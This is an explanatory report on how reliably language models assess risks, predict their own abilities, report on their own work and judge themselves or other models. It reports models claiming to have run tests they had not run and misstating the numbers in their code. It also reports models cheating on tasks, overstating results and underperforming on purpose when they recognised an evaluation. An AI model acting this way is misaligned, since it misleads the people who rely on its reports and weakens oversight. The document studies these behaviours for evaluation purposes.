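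The forestry, LITMUS and security-controls results look contradictory mainly because the tasks were so different. The experts who checked LITMUS compared a given risk with a given system and passage, and much of that is reading comprehension. Raters in the security study chose a number on a scale with only its ends defined, so two of them could see the same problems and still choose different numbers. The forestry model had to supply everything itself, including which assets mattered and how the machines depended on one another, and an error in any of these could lose the reader's trust. It was also by far the weakest of the models tested. Nobody has given one model all three tasks, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the model.

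### A panel of simulated experts

Some assessments need actual probabilities and amounts of money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks. One of their nine scenarios is ransomware, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand payment. They calculate the expected yearly loss as

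number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack succeeds only if all its steps work. The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimated the uplift, which is the change in each factor if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a hacking test and every easier one.

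The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), asking these four questions helps reduce overconfidence. The experts also wrote down their reasons, discussed their differences in a workshop led by people with a strong record in forecasting, and then individually gave a second set of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which combines private estimates with shared reasons so that experts can learn from each other without simply following the loudest member. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, the ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert.

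This takes weeks or months, so the team also tried a simulated panel. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security experts and had it answer as each of them. They prompted it to break the hacking task into steps, reason about what the ability to solve it would mean for an attacker, make a first estimate, examine its confidence range and give a final answer. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the team used only one round.

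The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70 percent. In some cases, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as large as the panel's.

### What close averages can hide

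Because the calculation multiplies its factors, modest gaps in them can produce a tenfold gap in the total. Suppose an attack has six steps and a panel puts the probability of each one 6 percent too low. The probability of success is then about 31 percent too low (0.94 to the sixth power is 0.69). If the panel also underestimates the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage by half each, the total falls to less than a tenth of its proper value, even though a check of the step probabilities alone would show close agreement.

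Matching averages can also hide a wrong pattern. If human experts put an attacker's chance of success at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent for five increasingly capable AI systems, and a simulated panel estimated 50 percent for each, both averages would be 50 percent. But the simulated estimates would imply that more capable AI doesn't improve the attacker's chances, so they would not help a regulator decide which level of capability calls for new safeguards.

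The actual error was smaller than in this example but of the same kind. For some factors, Claude gave less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although it was told in the prompt that the AI system could do both. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have reacted to how relevant each task seemed to the attack, or that it judged the difficulty better than they had when ranking the tasks. The human experts, who saw all the tasks together, may also have felt some pressure to give higher numbers for harder tasks. They were not perfectly consistent either, as one of them gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

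Model estimates can also understate the risk from rare, very large losses. Suppose a ransom is $100,000 in nine cases out of ten and $5 million in the tenth. The average is $590,000, so a panel that answers "about $100,000, give or take a little" is right about the typical case but underestimates the expected loss by a factor of almost six. Claude often replaced the wide, lopsided ranges in the baseline with narrow, symmetrical ones. This change, and Claude's view that current AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, made the calculated risk of espionage, and of ransomware against large companies, lower with AI than without it. The human experts became less certain and gave more weight to extreme losses as they considered more capable systems, while the simulated experts showed no clear pattern.

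The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this offers little reassurance because all five were the same model with different persona instructions. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and measured how much these instructions matter. In the first round, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the panelists had seen a summary of one another's arguments, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. An official who wants a second opinion should therefore try a different model before trying a different persona on the same one.

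Two models can make the same mistake. According to the briefing for one question, 30 percent of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five panelists run on each model multiplied the two figures and started their estimates from $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6 percent of the human median. They found the cause by reading the models' reasoning and could easily rerun the question, which is hard to do with a human panel after it has disbanded.

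Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on quantities with known answers, the success rates of various AI agents on three hacking tests. The panel estimated each agent's rate after being shown the other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average. But when the researchers hid the agents' and tests' names, the estimates became useless on two of the three tests. Much of the panel's skill came from information about the systems' reputations, which doesn't exist for a first-of-its-kind ferry. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test.

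Models don't always rate risks too low, so an official can't correct their estimates just by adding a margin. On an earlier question about the chance of creating working malware with AI help, Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the human experts in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Those experts were an unreliable standard for comparison. Their two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the closer panel by 5.0. Doing as well as the experts can therefore mean very little, and for catastrophes that have never happened, there is no record to show who is right.

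### Proposing safeguards

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a study of industrial maintenance, comes closest to testing proposed remedies. It asked models and people what action to take on faulty equipment. On 40 shared questions, 29 models averaged 56 percent and nine people averaged 45 percent. Seven models scored above the best person, who got 67.5 percent, but with so few questions none of those leads was statistically significant. Participants were not required to have certified expertise in fault detection, so the result does not show that models outperform specialists. Recommending a repair for a known fault also does not require the judgment needed to choose a safeguard for the ferry, where a gate that locks automatically could trap passengers in a fire.

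The tools need safeguards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a model to write hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include unlogged requests to the model, reports that combine output from different model versions, system descriptions altered to steer the analysis, and reports emailed with known errors. Mixed versions matter, given how much the choice of model changed the estimates in Lorenz and Fritz's study. If next year's assessment of the ferry shows a lower risk, the town should be able to tell whether the ferry became safer or the software changed.

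### How a long list misleads

A model can list 40 risks for an automated ferry in less than a minute. Many will be common ones, such as cyberattacks, loss of privacy and overreliance on automation, because a model learns from text and these risks appear in text about almost any automated system. But the people who work on the river may know of a local danger that no document mentions, such as a current that pulls hard to the left of the dock after heavy rain.

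LITMUS gives an example of a familiar risk with a weak link to the system being assessed. One of its sample summaries, for software that analyzes data to improve the running of a vehicle fleet, lists exposure to toxic content as a relevant risk with a probability of 0.98. The evidence is a passage saying that training data from public websites probably contains toxic material. That is true of a great many AI systems and is not specific to fleet management.

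The false alarm rates in the LITMUS test show how quickly such entries can fill a list. Suppose four of the 24 risk categories apply to a system, and the assessor asks GPT-OSS-120B about each one. It will probably find all four, but it will also flag 27 to 46 percent of the other 20, which adds five to nine false entries. Most of the nine to thirteen risks on the finished list would then be false, and a reviewer with only an afternoon may never reach the four that apply.

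A list can also include all four categories and still miss specific risks. "Lack of robustness" could cover the ferry's cameras in fog, its steering in a flood and its docking at night, but a list with that heading may mention none of them. The forestry assessment had the same weakness. It followed the structure of the security standard, and one expert said it had the main ingredients, but it left out much of what was particular to the site.

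Readers easily mistake length for completeness, and they may do so with the reasons given for an estimate. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, GPT-5.1 explained each estimate in an average of 736 characters, against 234 for the human experts, and used every type of argument more often. But a longer explanation did not indicate a different or more careful estimate. The types of argument in an explanation accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in the estimates, after the researchers controlled for the panel and the question.

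There is no agreed standard for when a set of risks is large enough. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop of 22 experts therefore saw many current risk totals as lower bounds, since a total covers only the scenarios that somebody included. Comparing a model's list with a second one from the same model does not help much, because both are likely to have the same gaps. STPA partly solves this problem. If the ferry has 15 commands and each needs four questions answered, a reader can check that the analysis contains 60 answers and see which are missing. However, this check cannot reveal a command that was left out of the description of the system.

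Six of the twelve forestry experts thought the generated assessment was useful and relevant despite its generic parts. Some saw the generic parts as an advantage, because specialists can concentrate on unusual dangers and forget the obvious ones. Nine saw value in having the model criticize an assessment that people had already written, and ten said they would use the tool in their work. For the ferry, this suggests asking the crew and dock staff for their list before asking the model what they forgot. If the town starts with the model's 40 risks, the staff may spend the meeting going through them and never mention the current.

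## What models can report about their own abilities and behavior

A model may not have special knowledge of its own abilities and behavior. Suppose a county payroll office wants a model to write small programs. The office could ask the model how many it would get right, which requests it would refuse and, after the work, whether it had tested what it wrote. It could instead look at a record of the model's work. The model's answers are useful only if they contain information the record lacks, or if they are accurate enough that the office doesn't need to keep a record.

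### Knowing what an outsider cannot

People can know they have a headache without looking for evidence, an advantage over outside observers that philosophers call privileged access. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models. Under its definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data, asked the same question, does not. GPT-4o's statement that it is GPT-4o probably fails this test, since OpenAI is likely to have put the fact in its training data or prompt. A model's correct statement that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers also fails if its training data contained many corrections of such calculations, because another model could have drawn the same conclusion from them.

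To test for privileged access, the researchers asked models about their own hypothetical behavior. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The model had to reply immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The researchers then gave it the phrase itself in a separate conversation to see what it wrote.

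The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. Both models then predicted Llama's answers on kinds of tasks left out of this training. The researchers also ran the experiment with the roles reversed. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

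| | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000. In another experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which were about GPT-4o. Where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent.

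Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then picks out the second character, which would explain why the ability disappears when the answer is long. Even after training, models could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the length of their own response, better than by always guessing the most common result. Before training, they did little better than this baseline on any of the questions. An office that asks a commercial model about itself is using a model without such training.

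One of the team's negative results concerns a form of sycophancy, which is closer to what an official might want to know about. They trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time, no better than GPT-4o, which was right 76.5 percent of the time using records of Llama's behavior.

Researchers also dispute what the successful predictions show. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict itself better than another does simply because the two have different training data or inclinations, not because it has privileged access to its own internal states. A stricter test is to compare the model with a very similar one. The paper did this for judgments about grammar and word choice and found no sign of privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π*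 (2026) reports that leading models did show such access on a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from outside inference, but the ability did not carry over easily from one model or task to another.

A model's self-knowledge can be useful even if an outsider could learn the same thing. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to behave in particular ways, for example to write insecure code, without describing the behavior in the training data. When asked, the models could describe it, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Someone who read the training data could have reached the same conclusion, so this is not introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition. But the payroll office will never see that data, so a warning from the model would be welcome. It is hard to know when to expect one, however. Blandfort and Pawar compared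 self-reports with behavior and found a correlation close to zero.

### Noticing an injected thought

These experiments compare a model's answers with its behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) instead tests whether a model can detect changes made directly to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "bread". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything.

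Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push toward agreement.

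The model often added details, such as the thought feeling like an intrusion, but Lindsey warns that these may be made up. When the prompt left out the explanation about injected thoughts and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass this test by detecting that something is odd, without representing its own state. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often reported these cases as injections. Even when given a separate option for manipulated text, they could not distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude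 models that Lindsey used, since nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

They also reexamined studies in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the models, so those results do not demonstrate privileged access.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an internal disturbance counts as introspection, provided the report depends on the disturbance and does more than translate it into words. Singh and colleagues reserve the term for a system that represents its own states as states. For an official, the definition matters less than whether the model's report distinguishes between causes, because a report that cannot is a poor guide to what went wrong.

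*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects an injected disturbance. Some components register the disturbance and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Before post-training, the model reported an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Post-training taught it to distinguish the two kinds of trial, but also seems to have hidden some of that ability. When the researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They suspect that training a model to deny having thoughts also makes it deny the injected one. If so, a model's denial partly reflects how its developer trained it.

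In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concluded that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies with special access need to show that their own models differ.

Even if Lindsey's interpretation is right, noticing a planted word one time in five doesn't show that a model can explain its decisions. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. If the payroll office asks a model why a program rounds overtime pay down, the model may give a plausible explanation that isn't the actual reason.

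### Predicting success before trying

The office may care less about how the model works than about which programs it can safely delegate. Before the model starts, the office could ask it to estimate its chance of success on each one. Suppose two models each make these estimates for the same 100 programs, and each later gets 50 right.

| | Stated chance of success | Programs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
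| Model A | 90% | 100 | 50 |
| Model B | 95% | 50 | 35 |
| | 85% | 50 | 15 |

Both models state an average 90 percent chance of success but succeed half the time, so both are overconfident by 40 percentage points. The office can use this record to correct the forecasts, reading A's 90 percent as 50, and B's 95 and 85 percent as 70 and 30. Both sets of forecasts then match the record, but A's still don't help the office decide what to delegate, because they are the same for every program. With B's, the office could give the model only the programs it rated at 95 percent and have a person write the rest. The model would then get 70 percent of its programs right instead of 50.

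Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. Adjusting a model's estimates afterward can correct overconfidence, but it can't make up for poor discrimination. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked 15 models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving Python programming tasks before attempting them. The models were overconfident and discriminated poorly.

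GPT-4.1, for example, gave itself a better than even chance of success on every task. The cutoff that best separated its successes from its failures was an estimate of 97 percent. The published results imply that the share of its successes rated above this cutoff was only about 20 percentage points higher than the share of its failures. A perfect forecaster would have a difference of 100 points, and Model B in the example has a difference of 40 (70 percent of its successes minus 30 percent of its failures).

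Barkan and colleagues found no apparent link between a model's ability and how well it knew its limits, though they had expected newer and more capable models to do better. Llama 3 70B, the weakest model they tested, was less overconfident than the others. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the figures may not describe current ones. The team also had to switch off the models' reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before giving its estimate. An office that lets a model reason first may get better estimates, but the model will have done part of the work before giving them.

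### Stated rules and actual conduct

The payroll office might next ask what the model would refuse to do, for example whether it would help someone look up a colleague's salary. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models such questions about 45 categories of harmful request. For each category, a model had to give its default response, any conditions for refusing or complying, and whether the wording of a request mattered. Mittal then sent the models test requests in fresh conversations, collecting 47,496 observations, and compared each response with the one the model's stated rule predicted.

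| | Categories with a claim to always refuse | Categories with no clear rule | Refused, original requests | Refused, reworded requests | Consistency with own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 67% | 23% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 66% | 14% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 56% | 19% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 94% | 75% | 0.80 |

The two models that most often claimed to refuse without exception were also the least consistent. With only four models, this could be chance, as Mittal acknowledges. o4-mini, the only reasoning model, followed its rules most consistently but often declined to state them, with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." Its score of 0.80 leaves out the categories where it declined. Counting those as failures would lower the score to 0.57, about the same as GPT-4.1's.

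A low score does not necessarily mean dangerous conduct. DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a friendly Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Few people would object to the post, so the error was in the stated rule. Conversely, a model whose stated rule was to help with any request, even a dangerous one, would be perfectly consistent if it did so.

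Some of the inconsistency may come from the method. Mittal demanded precise criteria in the prompt and warned that a test would follow, which may have pushed models toward absolute promises. The rewordings also include slang, misspellings and translations. A program first sorted the responses by searching for 48 refusal phrases such as "I cannot". If the list contained only English phrases, a long refusal in Chinese would have counted as compliance, and the sharp fall in refusals after rewording would be partly a measurement error. The original requests avoid this problem, and DeepSeek refused about two thirds of them, although by Mittal's reading of DeepSeek's rules it should have refused them all.

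DeepSeek also classified the stated rules of all four models, including its own, although Mittal describes it as external to them. This overlap seems to have mattered little, since GPT-4o agreed with 43 of the 45 classifications DeepSeek made of its own rules.

All four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories, so the office cannot learn one model's limits by asking another. If it changes suppliers, the answers it got before are out of date.

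### Reports on finished work

Reporting on work it has just done should be easier for a model, because the commands it ran and their results are usually still in the conversation, so it can check whether it ran a test without introspection. Yet Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes cases in which the model claimed to have run tests it had not run.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a subtler case, found while checking whether Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on programming tasks. An automatic grader had marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's accounts of them sounded so honest that peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. Reading the code showed that the solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had stated, and that the difference changed what the solutions did.

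Models can also overstate the value of their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026), models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on a biology exercise in which assessors judged Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", in part because it overrated minor variations on existing work.

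These failures call for different checks. A log of commands shows whether the model ran a test, and comparing the account with the code would have exposed the wrong numbers. Neither check shows whether the test was any good. Luo and colleagues found that agents' own checks often pass faulty work, so "I tested it and it works" can be a truthful report even when the program is faulty. Judging whether a method is new or important requires someone who knows the field.

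*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train models to admit misconduct. After GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives a second request for a confession, a full account of whether it followed its instructions. During training, the confession's score depends only on its honesty and does not affect the answer's score. If the model cheated on a test and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission. The method relies on the assumption that admitting a fault is an easier way to get a high score than covering it up convincingly.

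On tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of misconduct that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44 percent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The payroll office would want to know this share, and also how often the model confesses to things it did not do, since each false confession takes time to investigate.

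A model can only confess to faults it recognizes. If it has misunderstood the overtime rules, it may sincerely report that it followed them. Training it to be honest does not give it the missing knowledge, so confessions are better suited to revealing shortcuts than mistakes.

### When the model suspects a test

Researchers test models to learn how far to trust such reports, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the tests less reliable. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, compares it to how people in psychology experiments act differently when they know they are being watched. A model that thinks it is taking an honesty test may be more honest than usual. Its self-report could then match its behavior perfectly in the test, but neither would reliably indicate how the model behaves in ordinary use.

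Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment. In one of them, it told the tester, "I think you're testing me." Anthropic still considered the model safe but saw an urgent need for more realistic tests. Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models suspect a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's activations into text. When they applied it to Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

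Anthropic also used internal readings in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with tools for reading the activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. The score was 6 or higher in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) disputes how much anyone can learn from this figure.

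Anthropic defines a score of 6 or more to mean that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Taken literally, this means that awareness of a test influenced Mythos 5.2's actions in 43 percent of the audit. But cheema finds the wording confusing and the published results incomplete, and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. The choices could have been trivial, or the model could have avoided misconduct it would otherwise have committed. The figure also leaves out transcripts in which the model recognized the test without acting on it, which score between 2 and 5, so recognition may be more common than 43 percent. Because the audit uses staged scenarios, the figure does not measure how often the model suspects a test in everyday conversations.

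The direct way to measure the effect is to change only the model's belief. peralice made a simple version of this comparison with Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In one programming environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. These figures show that the effect can be large, but peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment that was easy to recognize as a trap.

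Test awareness does not always improve a model's behavior. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a method for strengthening or weakening this awareness in open models, and notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it concludes that complying would have no real consequences. Testers therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that a model always behaves somewhat worse outside tests.

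Evaluation awareness can distort measurements of ability. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo in its chain of thought, called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and deliberately underperformed to protect its deployment. The overview also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. METR recorded its agreement as "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals.

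The payroll office has one advantage over these testers because its everyday requests are real. It can save the model's forecasts, refusals and reports from ordinary work and compare them with the programs the model delivered. A legislator who questions a model at a hearing has no such record, and the hearing is at least as staged as a laboratory test.

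## Whether a model can judge itself or its maker independently

A water company asks a model to write a procedure for switching its pumps to backup power, then asks in the same conversation whether the procedure is safe. The answer is yes. The engineer in charge wants a more independent opinion, so she pastes the procedure into a new conversation with the same model, then into a model from another company. Finally, she looks up what the first model's developer has published about that model's safety.

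A judge can be independent in three ways. It is independent of authorship if it did not produce the work, of the author's errors if it tends to go wrong on different cases, and of the maker's interests if nobody who trained, pays or controls it gains from a favorable verdict. A judge can have one kind of independence without the others. A fresh copy of the model that wrote a procedure did not write it, but has the same gaps in its knowledge. A consultant whom the developer hires brings different knowledge but may hope to be hired again.

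### When the action is the model's own

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested 10 leading models for self-attribution bias, the tendency to judge their own actions more leniently. The 4,500 samples included ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. In one example, the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, and the models rated the click as 20 percent less risky than when they judged the same click in isolation.

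In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) looked for what triggers the effect by placing the same action in different parts of a conversation. Chat software labels each turn in a conversation as the user's or the assistant's. In the baseline version, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the assistant's turn, and the model rated it either in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question.

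A given model's average ratings of insecure code typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt said the code was written by that model, by another model or didn't name an author. Ratings changed much more when the code appeared in the assistant's turn, especially when the model really had written it. The engineer's new conversation is therefore an improvement, even if she mentions that the model wrote the procedure.

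For one set of code changes, software tests determined which ones worked. When GPT-5 rated its own changes in a new conversation, it scored 0.99 on a measure of how often a judge rates a working change above a faulty one. The score fell to 0.92 when a follow-up question asked for the rating, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the change in one reply. Ratings rose more for faulty changes than for working ones. This mostly leads the model to accept more faulty changes, so its approval is weaker evidence that a change works.

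In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. In another test, the researchers added comments to program code that encouraged models to write insecure changes. In one version, a model was five times as likely to approve such a change when it appeared as its own work. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

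When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code changes, it scored 0.99 even with the formats that had misled GPT-5. A self-check tested only on stored examples from other models may therefore look excellent but do worse on the model's own work. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown.

A new conversation removes a source of bias but gives the model no new knowledge. In 2023, GPT-4 judged its own Blocksworld plans under a separate prompt and still passed most of the faulty ones. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate errors that a model cannot recognize from errors that it can recognize but does not correct, by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with the same statement,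 it ended its turn without correcting it.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and calculates it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error and 28 percent after its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

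The likely cause of the blind spot is the text used in post-training. In several common dialogue collections, the typical example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, without training. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76.0 percent.

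These errors were planted, and models often find planted errors easier to fix than their own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known enough to see the rest. Opening a new conversation is still worthwhile for the engineer because it takes almost no effort, but it is unlikely to reveal most of what the model got wrong.

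### Favoring its own kind

Self-preference is a related bias in which a model rates text more highly when it comes, or is said to come, from the same model or model family, even if the model did not write the text in the current conversation. Khullar and colleagues summarize the early evidence. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognize its own text and linked this ability to a preference for it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri later suggested a simpler mechanism, in which models give higher scores to text they find predictable, including their own. However, a model that rates its own answer highest is not necessarily biased, since that answer may be the best one.

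Anthropic uses Claude models to grade other Claude models, so it has a practical reason to measure this bias. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with invented records of an AI agent at work. In some records, the agent misled its user or gave itself extra permissions. Each grader scored the same records twice, once after being told that Claude had produced them and once after being told that another leading model had.

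Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favored records labeled as Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points, which could have been chance. The decline has not been steady, since the later Opus 4.7 again tended to favor work it believed was Claude's. Anthropic found no significant bias in Claude Mythos 5, the next model in the Mythos line.

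This is good evidence that the label has little effect on these graders, but experiments by Khullar and colleagues suggest that the label was never the main danger. Naming the author hardly changed ratings, even for models with a strong self-attribution bias. Anthropic also chose records from a model that was not among the graders, so no grader could recognize its own writing. This isolates the effect of the label but doesn't test for favoritism based on familiar style or reasoning. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warns that a model may score well just because it reasons like its grader.

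### Different models, same mistakes

How much it helps to ask another company's model depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this using several hundred models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

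On a public ranking of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On a second ranking, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the average was 42 percent, against about 13 percent for random picks. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and an answer key can contain mistakes. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on the first ranking and 7 on the second, and it rose with the models' accuracy. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

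Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models are. Good models agree often because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and pick the same wrong option on a little over 1 percent, so they would agree on about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, the score is about 0.42. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The full version also accounts for the probability a model gives to each option.

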